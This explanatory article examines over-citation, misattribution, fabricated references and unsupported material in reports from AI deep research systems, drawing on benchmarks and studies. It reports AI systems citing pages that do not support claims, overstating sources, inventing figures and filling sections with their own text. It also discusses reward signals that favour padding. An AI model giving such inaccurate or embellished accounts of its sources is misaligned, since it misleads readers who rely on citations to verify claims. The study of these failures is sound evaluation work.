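# Over-citation and unsupported material in AI-generated research reports

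## How a research report and its citations fit together

A deep research system is an AI system that searches in many steps, reads sources and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each offer one, and people use them for literature reviews, market analysis and other work that might take a person days. The reports resemble scholarship, with links after many of the sentences, but the links do not always match the sentences they follow. A report may have more citations than its statements need, which is called over-citation, and it may also contain material that no source supports.

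### From question to report

Simpler systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches once for passages that resemble the user's question and a language model writes an answer from them. Deep research replaces the single search with a loop. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), divides the loop into query planning, information acquisition, memory management and answer generation.

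Planning means breaking the question into smaller ones. A system can write all the smaller questions at once, which is fast, but then no question can draw on the answer to another. It can also write them one at a time, basing each on the last result, or explore several branches and abandon the poor ones. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can review and change the plan before the research begins.

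The agent, a language model that uses tools such as a search engine in a loop, then starts searching. *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025) describes Google's agent as writing queries, reading the results, identifying gaps and searching again. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, puts a typical task at about 80 searches and 250,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word). A deeper task may take 160 searches and 900,000 tokens. Most tasks should finish within 20 minutes.

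No report can hold all of that text, so the system takes notes. Câmara, Slot and Zavrel (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, describe a system built at the Amsterdam company Zeta Alpha in enough detail to follow a citation through it:

1. An "orchestrator" agent writes a plan and a list of tasks. Each task has a search query and a description of what to look for.
2. Several "reader" agents go through the documents in batches and extract snippets that bear on the task. Each snippet carries a tag computed from the web address of its source.
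3. An "aggregator" agent merges the snippets for each task into a mini-report. It removes duplicates, discards weak evidence and keeps the tags.
4. The orchestrator checks for gaps and either issues new tasks or calls the writer.
5. A "writer" agent combines the mini-reports into the final text, and the system turns the tags into a reference list.

The writer, in other words, composes from notes on notes. The web pages themselves are two steps back.

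*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes the same process in general terms. At step $t$ the system holds a research state $s_{t-1}$, which contains the plan, the evidence so far and any working notes. It picks an action (plan, search, read, analyze or synthesize), gets an output and updates the state. After the last step it generates the report from the final state. Searching and reading bring in outside evidence, while planning, analysis and synthesis produce the model's own text, and all of it goes into the same state. A sentence in the report may therefore come from a web page or from the model's own notes, and only the citation marks the difference in the finished prose.

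Systems also differ in when they add citations. At Zeta Alpha, a reader agent tags evidence as it extracts it, and the tag stays with the evidence from then on. In the system Anthropic described in mid-2025 in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a lead agent splits the question among subagents, which search in parallel, and then combines their findings. A separate "CitationAgent" then goes through the documents and the report to find places for citations. When evidence is tagged early, successive agents may rewrite a sentence until it no longer matches the tagged snippet. An agent that adds citations at the end has to find sources that fit sentences already written.

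### What a citation promises

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as a link from a statement to a document that supports it. By that definition, a citation is an assertion, and it can be wrong even when the statement it's attached to is right. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026), scholars use citations to give evidence that the earlier work exists and reports what they claim, to let readers trace a finding back to its data and methods, and to give credit. AI companies mostly advertise the tracing. OpenAI offers citations "so you can verify the information", and Google recommends that users review them.

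The unit of analysis is the *statement*, one checkable assertion taken from a report. A sentence may contain several statements, each called a *cited statement* if it has a citation attached and an *uncited statement* otherwise. Splitting a report into statements takes some care because fragments lose their meaning. For example, in a sentence about the emperor penguin, the word "tallest" may have its own citation, but a reader can check it only as part of the full statement that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

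*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test of whether a source supports a statement, and most later work uses a similar one. The passages *P* that a system offers for a statement *s* support it if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The wording need not match. In the paper's example, the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out passes, even though the source gives only his date of birth, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, so the reader has to do the subtraction.

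A source *supports* a statement if a reader of the source alone would accept the statement, including its figures and qualifications. A page reporting that "most" people agreed therefore doesn't support "72 percent agreed", and a study of Twitter doesn't support a claim about all social media.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a citation supports a statement. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the medical answers in Google's AI Overviews, the short summaries above the search results, and used four verdicts: supported, unsupported, uncited and indeterminate. A statement was "indeterminate" if at least one cited page could not be retrieved and none of the readable ones supported it. The study could score 12,175 of the 24,060 statements against a cited source.

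### Six statements about a library

Suppose someone asks a deep research system about Sunday opening at the public library in Norbridge, an invented town. The system finds four sources. Source A is the library's annual report, B is an article in the local newspaper, C is a national guide to Sunday opening that never mentions Norbridge, and D is a short account of a survey of the library's users. The system's report contains these six statements.

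| | Statement | Cites | Sources that support it | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The library began opening on Sundays in March 2023. | A | A | Yes | Sound |
| S2 | About 400 people visit on an average Sunday. | A, B, C | A and B, each alone | Yes | Over-citation |
| S3 | 72 percent of users want Sunday opening to continue. | D | None; D has "most users" and no figure | Unknown | Misattribution |
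| S4 | Public libraries lend books. | None | None needed | Yes | Common knowledge |
| S5 | The library building was once a corn exchange. | None | None | Yes | Unsupported material |
| S6 | No other library in the county opens on Sundays. | None | None | No, two others do | Unsupported material |

*Over-citation* means attaching or listing sources that add no support, because they are irrelevant or because other sources already suffice. In S2, source A is enough to support the figure of 400, so B is redundant, and C is irrelevant because it only shares the topic. However, B would be worth citing if the newspaper counted the visitors itself, though it adds very little if the reporter copied the number from the annual report. The term also covers sources in the final list that support nothing in the text.

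*Misattribution* means citing a real source for something it does not say, as S3 does. Strictly, C in S2 fits this definition too, but A supports the statement there, so C only wastes the reader's time. C would count as a misattribution if it stood alone. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts misattributions into nine categories. Three can be found just by reading carefully: a changed number, a reversed finding and a wrong name. Four require comparing meanings: a claim broader than the source, a claim narrower than the source, a source that supports only half of the sentence, and an irrelevant source. The remaining two are mangled technical terms and a catch-all category. S3 is a case of partial evidence, since D supports the claim of a majority but does not give the 72 percent figure. If D had given 58 percent, S3 would contain a numeric error.

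*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for deep research systems, reports a case in which OpenAI's system credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" with a way of training models to write database queries. The cited paper does describe the method, but none of its authors is named Kulkarni. People make such mistakes too. Liu and colleagues cite a review of the medical literature by Jergas (2015), which estimated that about a quarter of quotations misreport their source, roughly half of them seriously.

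A *fabricated reference* is a citation to a page or work that never existed. None of the six statements has one, but S1 would if the system had made up the annual report. Li and colleagues found that gemini-2.5-pro had supported a sentence about counting bus passengers with a plausible ResearchGate address that led to no page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that even models with web search still invented between 3 and 13 percent of the web addresses they gave. Some fabrications are only partial. Among 100 fabricated references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, Ansari classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as partly corrupted, with some details right and others wrong.

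Looking up a cited work can expose a fabricated reference, but detecting a misattribution requires reading the work. Even the lookup can mislead, because a link that fails today may have worked last year. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of search and deep research products, found that about 15 percent of the sources those products listed returned an error when opened, some because of paywalls.

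*Unsupported material* is whatever goes beyond what the report's sources support. S5 and S6 are clear cases. S4 also goes beyond the sources, but no reader wants a citation for it, and Li and colleagues remove common knowledge before they check uncited statements. Another name for unsupported material is *content overage*. The conclusion of *ReportBench* lists "content overage" among the strengths of deep research products, but this is almost certainly a misprint for "coverage", so Li and colleagues are not a source for this use of the term.

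The errors can overlap. The figure in S3 appears in none of the four sources, so it is unsupported even though it has a citation. If the annual report had contained the 72 percent, the figure would be supported and only the citation would be wrong. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues distinguish these cases with two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. They tick a cell in the first grid if the statement cites the source, and in the second if the source supports the statement. A citation tick without a matching support tick marks an inaccurate citation. A statement with no support ticks is unsupported, whether or not it has a citation. The third and fourth columns of the table above hold the same information as the grids.

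### True, and supported by the source

The sources support neither S5 nor S6, yet one of them is true. A statement can also be supported but false. If the library's annual report had mistakenly printed "March" instead of "May", S1 would be false, but A would still support it and the citation would be correct.

Rashkin and colleagues accept this consequence on purpose. Their test does not judge facts, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, think evaluators have relied too heavily on *citation faithfulness*, whether the cited source backs the claim. They separate it from *factual correctness*, whether the claim is true, and point out that a report can cite its sources accurately and still be wrong or out of date. This happens most easily when a source is old. For example, one of their test questions is about the legal status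 of TikTok in the United States, and a page from January 2024 could support every word of an answer that had since become false.

Checking whether a source supports a statement is different from checking whether the statement is true. A reader can find out whether D supports S3 by reading D. To find out whether S6 is true, the reader has to look beyond the report and its sources, because they contain no evidence about it. A reader who has only the report cannot tell S5 from S6.

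### Counting the errors

One measure researchers use is the *match rate*, the share of cited statements that agree with the source they cite. In the Norbridge report, S1 and S2 match and S3 does not, so the match rate is two out of three. The match rate does not count uncited statements, so a system could add fifty invented statements like S6 without changing it.

*Citation recall* is the share of statements fully supported by the sources they cite, taken together. Uncited statements do count here, so recall is two out of six, or two out of five if the count excludes common knowledge. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support their statement. The report has five citations: one on S1, three on S2 and one on S3. C and D contribute nothing, so precision is three out of five.

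*Coverage* is the share of the relevant facts or literature that a report includes, regardless of how well its citations fit. If the Norbridge report omits the cost of the Sunday staff, its coverage is poor even if every citation fits perfectly.

Each of these numbers comes from many small decisions about whether a source supports a statement or whether a fact belonged in the report. Researchers give most of them to an *LLM judge*, a large language model used to make such decisions or to rate a report's quality. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 decisions about support alone, more than they could afford to pay people to make.

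## Why reports attach too many citations

A deep research system can write a citation together with the sentence, add it after the text is finished, or carry it over from its notes. Each method produces surplus citations in a different way. Developers also have a reason to supply more citations, because users tend to prefer reports that have more of them and benchmarks tend to score those reports higher.

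### Citing while writing

The most direct way to get a language model to cite sources is to give it numbered passages and instruct it to put the right number after each statement. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026), which trains models to cite this way, calls the method efficient because the model generates the text and citations in a single pass. But its success depends on how precisely the model follows the formatting instructions.

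Those instructions can set a minimum number of citations without a maximum. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that required at least one citation for every factual claim but set no upper limit, and a single tag could point to a whole range of source sentences. *DeepRubric* (2026) trains a deep research agent with a prompt that allows it to cite only snippets its own searches returned. This guards against fabricated references, but an agent can still attach five genuine snippets where one would be enough.

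*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the paper whose definition of a citation appears above. It describes much the same behavior in Command-R+, a Cohere model specially trained to answer from supplied documents. The researchers gave the model five Wikipedia passages per question. On average, it cited three of them for each statement, although the median statement was only four tokens long.

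In one of their examples, the model was asked how long a character named Gabby spent in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. It attached two citations to the word "novel" and three to the title, which the question had already given, but none to the answer, "three months". Low-value citations like these can skew any measure that averages over all of a report's citations.

### Matching sources to a finished text

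A system can also write first and look for sources afterwards. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes a procedure in which a program searches with the question and the finished answer, then uses the documents it retrieves for the citations. Some programs also edit the answer. RARR, an early example, looks for evidence for any model's output and revises the unsupported parts while keeping as much of the rest as possible. Another variant uses signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns, to trace which passage a sentence came from. Anthropic's CitationAgent also adds citations after the text is written.

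A search ranks pages by how closely they resemble the query. In the Norbridge example, a search for "72 percent of users want Sunday opening to continue" would probably rank source D first, because it describes the survey, and the national guide, source C, not far below, although neither contains the figure. A search nearly always returns something, so a program that can't leave a sentence uncited will add a citation even to an unsupported sentence.

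### Inheriting citations from notes

In a system like the one at Zeta Alpha, claims get their citations before the writer agent starts the report. Suppose one reader agent extracts "about 400 people visit on an average Sunday" from source A, and another extracts "Sunday attendance is around 400" from source B. The aggregator merges the two into one line. If it keeps both source tags, that line already has a redundant citation when the writer agent receives it.

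The writer may then join this line to the next one in the notes, say "Sunday opening is popular across the country", from source C. The combined sentence carries A, B and C, and a reader can't tell which source goes with which half. If a later edit cuts the half about the country, C may remain, which produces statement S2 in the table above. Dropping a tag by mistake would leave a statement with no source, so a cautiously designed system keeps every tag.

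This account is an inference from how the system works. It is not a count of actual cases.

### Whether the timing matters

Saxena and colleagues compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards. They tested eight methods, four of each kind, and ran all but one of them on the same small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. They used four datasets:

- ALCE has general questions with short sources.
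- LongBench-Cite has questions about long documents.
- REASONS has sentences from scientific papers, which the model must match to the works they cite.
- FEVER has short factual claims to verify.

Most of these datasets suit only one kind of method, so the researchers adapted them. With ALCE, for example, they had the model draft an answer without citations and then attached citations to the draft.

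The fairest comparison is between the two plain retrieval methods, which differ mainly in timing. In the table, precision is the share of a method's citations that appear on the dataset's list of correct citations. Coverage, which this study defines more narrowly, is the share of the listed citations that appear in the answer.

| Dataset | Precision, citing while writing | Precision, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
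|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 42% | 44% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite | 16% | 10% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS | 27% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER | 78% | 72% | 70% | 75% |

Citing after writing gave higher coverage on every dataset, though the gap on REASONS is tiny. Precision was about the same or slightly lower. On LongBench-Cite, citing after writing had a precision of 10 percent, which means about nine citations that were not on the list for every one that was, compared with about five for citing while writing. Some of those may be good sources that the list omits, so the figure may overstate the number of bad citations.

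Saxena and colleagues conclude that citing while writing suits work where precision matters most. The results for their more elaborate methods support this on FEVER but not on ALCE. On FEVER, citing while writing reached 100 percent precision, against 83 percent for citing afterwards, but covered only 27 percent of the list, against 74 percent. On ALCE, citing afterwards had the higher precision, at 63 percent against 24 percent. The method that cites afterwards also verifies its citations, which may well matter more than the timing.

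Two librarians also rated 100 outputs for each method on each dataset. They judged that every claim had proper support in 78 percent of the outputs with citations added afterwards and in 69 percent of the others. They found citations that were invented or came from outside the reference collection in 37 percent of the first group and 41 percent of the second. These averages include methods that did no retrieval, so a real product of either kind would probably do better.

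The paper defines coverage and citation recall in almost the same words but reports 75 percent coverage and 32 percent recall for one method on ALCE, which is a further weakness in its measurements. The answers were at most 256 tokens long, so the study provides little direct evidence about reports of several thousand words. It does show that retrieval can matter more than when citations are added. On FEVER, adding a search step to the model that cites while writing raised its combined score for precision and recall from 27 to 77 percent.

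### When the answer comes before the source

A citation can support a statement and still misrepresent where the statement came from. If someone asks for the capital of Germany, a model can produce "Berlin" from its training alone and then cite a document that mentions Berlin. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. They call a citation *faithful* only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the claim and causally influenced it. By this standard, citations found by a separate search after the answer is written are unfaithful by design.

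Post-rationalization, or finding sources for an answer after writing it, helps to explain over-citation. When the answer doesn't depend on any one document, every document containing the right words is a candidate for citation. A reader who only wants to check a statement may not mind that its source was found later, since the source can support it just as well.

Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command-R+ with real search engine questions. They reasoned that adding an irrelevant document should not change a faithful model's citations. So they took a short cited phrase from one of the model's answers, pasted it at the end of an irrelevant document, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had been asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and had answered "Carl Weathers" with two citations. The researchers added that name to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the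 Union address. The model gave the same answer but now cited three documents, including the Nixon passage.

The researchers planted phrases in three kinds of document. They counted only cases where the model repeated its original statement. It did so 63 to 70 percent of the time.

| Document with the planted phrase | Cases counted | Model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
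| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before, for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The most important result for research reports is the jump from 12 percent to more than half. A page on the right topic that happens to contain the right phrase is very likely to be cited, and a deep research system collects many pages on the right topic. Applying this result to research reports is an inference, however, because the experiment used short answers and five passages.

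The figure in the paper's abstract, "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", is a share of planted documents under one condition, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that were unfaithful.

It's also less certain that the model had its answer before it chose its citations. To check that the planted documents were useless, the researchers gave the model only those documents. It still produced the original statement in 14 to 21 percent of cases, when they had expected almost none. With the documents it had originally cited, it did so in only about 30 to 40 percent. The planted words may have worked as a hint, or the model may have answered from memory. The experiment directly shows only that matching words can attract a citation.

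Contrary to common practice, Wallat and colleagues argue that if a statement comes from the model's memory, the system should leave it uncited or name "model memory" as the source. Scoring systems by citation recall encourages the opposite, because an uncited statement lowers the score.

### What users prefer

The best evidence on users comes from Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. They ran a public website where visitors asked a question, received answers from two anonymous AI models with web search, and could vote for the better one. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries.

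To see what went along with winning, they used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise contests into ratings. With features of the answers added, the probability that answer $A$ beats answer $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \beta_k x_k)}}$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the ratings of the two AI models, $x_k$ is the normalized difference between their answers in feature $k$, such as the number of citations, and $\beta_k$ is the weight of that feature. A positive $\beta_k$ means answers with more of the feature tend to win.

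The $\beta$ for the number of citations was 0.209. A one-unit difference on the normalized scale would change the odds between two equally rated models from even to about 55 to 45.

Miroyan and colleagues then tested whether citation quality mattered to voters. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the page it cited. The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations were nearly the same, at 0.285 and 0.273, and contradicting citations had no significant effect. Many of the irrelevant citations came close to supporting their claims. For example, the page covered a neighboring subject, or the claim went slightly further than its source. A voter would have had to open the page to notice.

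The researchers call their analysis purely correlational. Citations were not assigned to answers at random, so the coefficients cannot show that adding a citation to an answer would win it more votes. Users also preferred longer answers ($\beta$ = 0.334), which have room for more citations. Models that read more of the web cited more sources, and their answers may have been better. An experiment could test whether citations themselves win votes by showing people the same answer with different numbers of citations.

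Miroyan and colleagues switched off inline citations in a later comparison in case they biased the votes. The answers on their site were short, with about six or seven citations for most kinds of question. No one knows whether a reader who prefers seven citations to four would also prefer 110 to 40.

### What benchmarks count

A benchmark's effect on citations is easier to establish, because it follows from the scoring formula. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, set 100 expert-written research tasks in 22 fields. A language model extracts every pair of a statement and a web address it cites, and judges whether the page supports the statement. For task $t$, let $N_{u,t}$ be the number of different pairs and $N_{s,t}$ the number with support. With $|T|$ tasks in all, the two citation scores are

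$$\text{Citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t} \frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}} \qquad\qquad \text{Effective citations} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t} N_{s,t}$$

A report without any citations gets an accuracy of zero for its task.

Du and colleagues intend the count of effective citations to measure how much verifiable information a report contains. The count is useful because a report with a single, correctly cited statement would get a perfect score on accuracy alone.

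But the count can rise without any new information. The benchmark merges duplicates only when two statements cite the same web address for the same fact, so one fact with two addresses counts twice. In the Norbridge report, three of the five citations are supported, so it has three effective citations and an accuracy of 60 percent. The redundant source B improves both scores, because without it the report would have two effective citations and an accuracy of 50 percent.

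Irrelevant citations, unlike redundant ones, can lower a report's accuracy. An extra citation with probability $p$ of counting as supported adds $p$ to the expected number of effective citations, so the count can never fall, but it lowers expected accuracy if $p$ is below the report's current accuracy. A developer who tracked only the count would attach every source with the slightest chance of support. A developer who also tracked accuracy would leave out sources unlikely to count as support but keep every redundant one.

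The systems' scores from spring 2025 differed widely, and their makers have since replaced those products. The last column is an estimate from the two averages.

| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report | Unsupported citations per report (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 81% | 111 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78% | 41 | 12 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90% | 31 | 3 |
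| Grok Deeper Search | 84% | 8 | 2 |

Gemini also had the highest score for report quality, but its citations can't have directly raised that score, because Du and colleagues remove all citations before grading quality. The incentive to add citations therefore comes only from the citation scores. According to the abstract of *DeepResearch Bench*, both scores were still in use when the benchmark appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

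Other benchmarks penalize missing citations. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores reports on 101 tasks using 2,593 criteria written by experts, each with a weight between −5 and +5. A report's score is the weighted sum of the criteria it meets, with half credit for partial success, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

In one task, on whether social media has done society more good than harm, a report loses 4 points if it makes blanket statements without citations, especially about mental health. In the 2026 version, Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scoring with this criterion and two others, worth +5 for covering at least five areas of society and +3 for discussing regulation. A report that covers five areas, skips regulation and makes uncited blanket statements scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125, on these three criteria. Adding citations to the same statements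 raises the score to 5/8, or 0.625. A full rubric has at least 20 criteria, so the real gain would be much smaller.

The penalty applies only to this task, and it's reasonable, since sweeping claims about mental health ought to have sources. But its wording invites padding. In the paper's illustration of how experts revise each other's drafts, the criterion first penalizes claims "without any proof" and, after revision, claims "without citations". The benchmark has a separate category of criteria for whether references support the claims, but the language model that grades the report receives only the report and the criterion, with instructions to judge from the report alone. It can't compare the claim with the cited page, so an irrelevant link would probably be enough to avoid the penalty, though Sharma and colleagues did not test this.

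The rubrics of ResearchQA, a benchmark with about 21,400 questions, also include citation checks, as *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

### From rewards to training

Developers can use votes and benchmark scores as training signals, and a model trained on them might learn to cite more. On their ICLR slides, Miroyan and colleagues list Olmo 3, an open language model, as an example of a model whose training used the Search Arena data. If its developers trained it to produce the answers that voters preferred, the training signal included voters' preference for citations, even irrelevant ones.

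The slides don't report whether Olmo 3 cites more as a result. None of the studies in this section compares a model's citations before and after training on such a reward, so the effect of training is unknown. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model, one with a reward that favors citations and one without, and comparing the number of citations per statement in their reports.

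The effect may not be simple. Developers can choose measures that discourage padding. *DeepRubric* evaluates its agent on citation precision as well as recall, for example, and irrelevant citations lower precision. In Search Arena, the three models with the highest win rates were all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Miroyan and colleagues found that these models cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, apparently because they filtered out irrelevant pages first.

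## How unsupported material gets into a report

Unlike a surplus citation, unsupported material is a fault in the sentence itself. It can come from the model's memory, from a source the model has overstated, or from facts it has combined. The model may also use it to fill a part of the report for which the search found nothing.

### Memory from training

Text that a language model learned from in training, before it ran any searches, can end up in a report. A likely example is the ReportBench case in which OpenAI's system credited a paper to "Kulkarni", who didn't write it. Li and colleagues found that a real Kulkarni had published on the same subject, training models to write database queries, in a paper the report never cited. They suspect that the model had seen similar material in training and credited Kulkarni's contribution to the wrong paper.

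The system may instead have opened Kulkarni's paper during its search and mixed up two sets of notes. The finished report would look the same either way, so an auditor would need the search history to tell which happened.

An experiment in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) provides firmer evidence about memory. Zyskind asked six current models whether anyone had already studied particular research questions. In one test, Zyskind took questions that published papers had answered and changed one or two core parts of each, such as the method or the outcome, so that no known paper answered the new version. The models received the original paper and three others on the same topic. Zyskind then replaced the original with another paper on the topic and asked again.

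Many answers contained hedges, such as calling an open question partly studied. Removing the original paper cut the share of hedged answers by 47 percentage points when the model did not remember the paper, but by only 14 points when it did. Among answers written without the paper, 81 percent of those that still named it were hedged, compared with 17 percent of the others.

Remembered material may well be true, like the corn exchange in the Norbridge report. But the reader has no source to check it against.

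### Stretching a source

Zyskind also measured how much models overstate what a paper covers, using 40 questions from papers newly accepted at the Conference on Language Modeling. The papers had appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results. Since reviewers had accepted the work as new, the right answer to every question was that nobody had studied it. The six systems were GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic.

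GPT-6 Sol was asked whether a model can predict what a person will reveal about themselves in a conversation from just a few of their earlier privacy choices. It answered "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open" and cited a paper on simulating users' privacy decisions. That paper tests other privacy settings and uses a much longer history of each user. When Zyskind asked the same model for a plain yes or no based on the same evidence, it answered no.

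Two language models recorded, on a scale from 0 to 4, how fully each cited paper addressed the question according to the answer. A separate grader, GPT-6 Astra, rated the paper's actual coverage on the same scale without seeing the answer. A 4 means the paper answers the question, a 3 means one core part differs, and a 2 means several do. Zyskind calls a claim of 3 or 4 a *near-match claim* and counts it as wrong if the grader rated the paper 2 or lower.

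| Source of the papers | Near-match claims | Wrong | Wrong claims the models rejected when checking the paper separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own search | 43 | 34 (79%) | 31 of 34 |
| The same list for every model | 38 | 26 (68%) | 21 of 26 |

The models usually detected the overstatement when they checked the paper on its own, so most of these errors seem to arise when the model writes the answer, not when it reads the paper.

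The counts are small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 68 percent runs from 38 to 100. The grader was also one of the systems under test, although the other five rejected 25 of their own 28 wrong claims from the live searches. The percentages cover only the strongest claims about earlier work, so they don't mean that two-thirds of all citations are wrong.

The sources closest to the question are the most likely to bring unsupported material into a report. In the tests with altered questions, Zyskind looked at papers that differed from the question in several core parts. The models called such a paper a near match 48 percent of the time if it was the paper the original question was based on, and 6 percent of the time otherwise.

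### Joining facts from several sources

A writer can also take facts from several sources and draw a conclusion that appears in none of them. This is often legitimate. The test by Rashkin and colleagues lets a reader subtract George Harrison's date of birth from an album's release date, for example. Suppose the sources supply the facts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and the report concludes $c$. The conclusion is a fair inference if

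$$p_1, \dots, p_n \Rightarrow c$$

for a reader with ordinary background knowledge. It is content overage if the step works only with an extra premise $h$ that no source supplies:

$$p_1, \dots, p_n, h \Rightarrow c$$

Suppose Norbridge's annual report gives an average of 400 visitors on Sundays and 300 on Saturdays. This supports the claim that Sundays are busier than Saturdays, but not the claim that Sunday opening has brought more people into the library, because the Sunday visitors may be people who used to come on other days.

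*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) describes a case in which Gemini's system estimated the size of the Chinese market for the carbon strips that metro trains use to draw electric current. The system assumed that each vehicle needs new strips about six times a year, a figure from a 2017 industry report on high-speed trains. Using that figure adds the premise that metro trains wear out their strips at the same rate as high-speed trains. The system had also found a 2023 paper on strip wear on a Guangzhou metro line, and it cited that paper elsewhere in the report without using it for the estimate. Such an estimate is normally proportional to the replacement rate, so if metro trains needed new strips only three times a year, the estimate would be twice as high as it should be.

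Sometimes the extra premise is that the search would have found any exception. Statement S6, that no other library in the county opens on Sundays, could easily arise this way. Zyskind cites a related error from another study, in which a model dismissed a new combination of ideas after finding its components in separate papers, although this didn't show that anyone had combined them.

Automatic checks struggle with this distinction. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) check the claims in a system's working notes as well as those in its report. If no document supports a claim in the notes, their program checks whether it is consistent with claims that have already passed. This leaves room for reasoning, but consistency is a weak standard. For example, the claim that Sunday opening brought in more people is consistent with both attendance figures, but they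 don't establish that it is true.

An inference in the notes can also become a premise for later steps. Zhan and colleagues tested six systems on 100 tasks chosen to provoke errors. In Gemini's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the research. But fewer than 2 percent of planned steps relied on an earlier false or unsupported claim.

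### Sections with nothing to put in them

A system often writes its outline before it has search results, so some headings may have no evidence to go under them. Introductions and conclusions probably pose a similar problem, because they call for general statements about why a subject matters or where it is heading, and few sources contain such statements ready-made.

In another case from Zhang and colleagues, Perplexity's system had to review 20 years of research on chemicals that protect carbon steel from corrosion, using statistics from bibliographic databases. It planned 11 chapters but could not access the databases, so it kept the plan and filled the chapters with text of its own.

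A request for data, like an empty heading, can lead a model to add unsupported material. Asked to write an essay on three investors using authoritative figures, Kimi K2 stated that the family fund of the Chinese investor Duan Yongping had earned an audited 30.2 percent a year from 2003 to 2023. Zhang and colleagues think the model probably invented this, because detailed results for a private investor like Duan are not generally public.

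Having to fill space can also lead to repetition. When OpenManus, an open-source agent, had to write at least 10,000 words on AI in schools, it presented the same UNESCO and OECD guidelines in three chapters. This repetition is tedious, but it doesn't add unsupported material.

Zhan and colleagues tested research systems on 25 questions altered so that no answer existed. Gemini's system never recognized this, and OpenAI's did so for 28 percent of the questions. A system can do well on this test just by giving up on most questions. An open-source system from Salesforce recognized 80 percent of the altered questions as unanswerable, but it answered none of the 25 ordinary questions correctly.

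### How much of the failure is invention

Zhang and colleagues drew their cases from a larger effort to classify what goes wrong in deep research. Language models and human experts sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. These were the most common:

| Type of failure | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 19% |
| Too little searching for outside information | 16% |
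| Shallow analysis | 11% |
| Wrong style, format or level for the task | 11% |
| Misunderstood request | 11% |
| No verification of sources | 9% |

The 19 percent is a share of failures, not of reports or statements. The researchers call this type "strategic content fabrication" and define it as plausible but unfounded methods, data or case studies. The word "strategic" suggests intent, which readers can't establish from a report's text. The researchers also found that invented content tends to accompany poor searching, which fits the idea that models invent material to fill gaps.

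The classification relied heavily on language models, which can mistake true statements for inventions. In a sample analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro called two events dated July 2025 "entirely false future events", although the paper came out that December. The model may have been wrong about the current date. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found similar mistakes in *DeepResearch RewardBench*. In 7.7 percent of the 52 cases they examined in which LLM judges had picked the wrong report, the judge mistook true facts for fabrications because of gaps in its knowledge. However, human experts and a language model agreed closely when they sorted failures by two of the systems into the taxonomy's three broad groups.

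*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records 12,712 instances of 45 failure patterns in agents that carry out their own research projects. Two of the five most common were letting work proceed despite critical flaws and leaving contrary evidence unaddressed. The systems differed most in how much they fabricated, so fabrication may depend more on the model than other failures do.

### What rewards the extra text

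Visitors to Search Arena preferred longer answers and answers with more citations. Developers often use preferences like these to train a *reward model*, which predicts the answer people would choose, and then train the main model to score well on it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how the main model learns to write longer answers because they score higher, whether or not they are more accurate.

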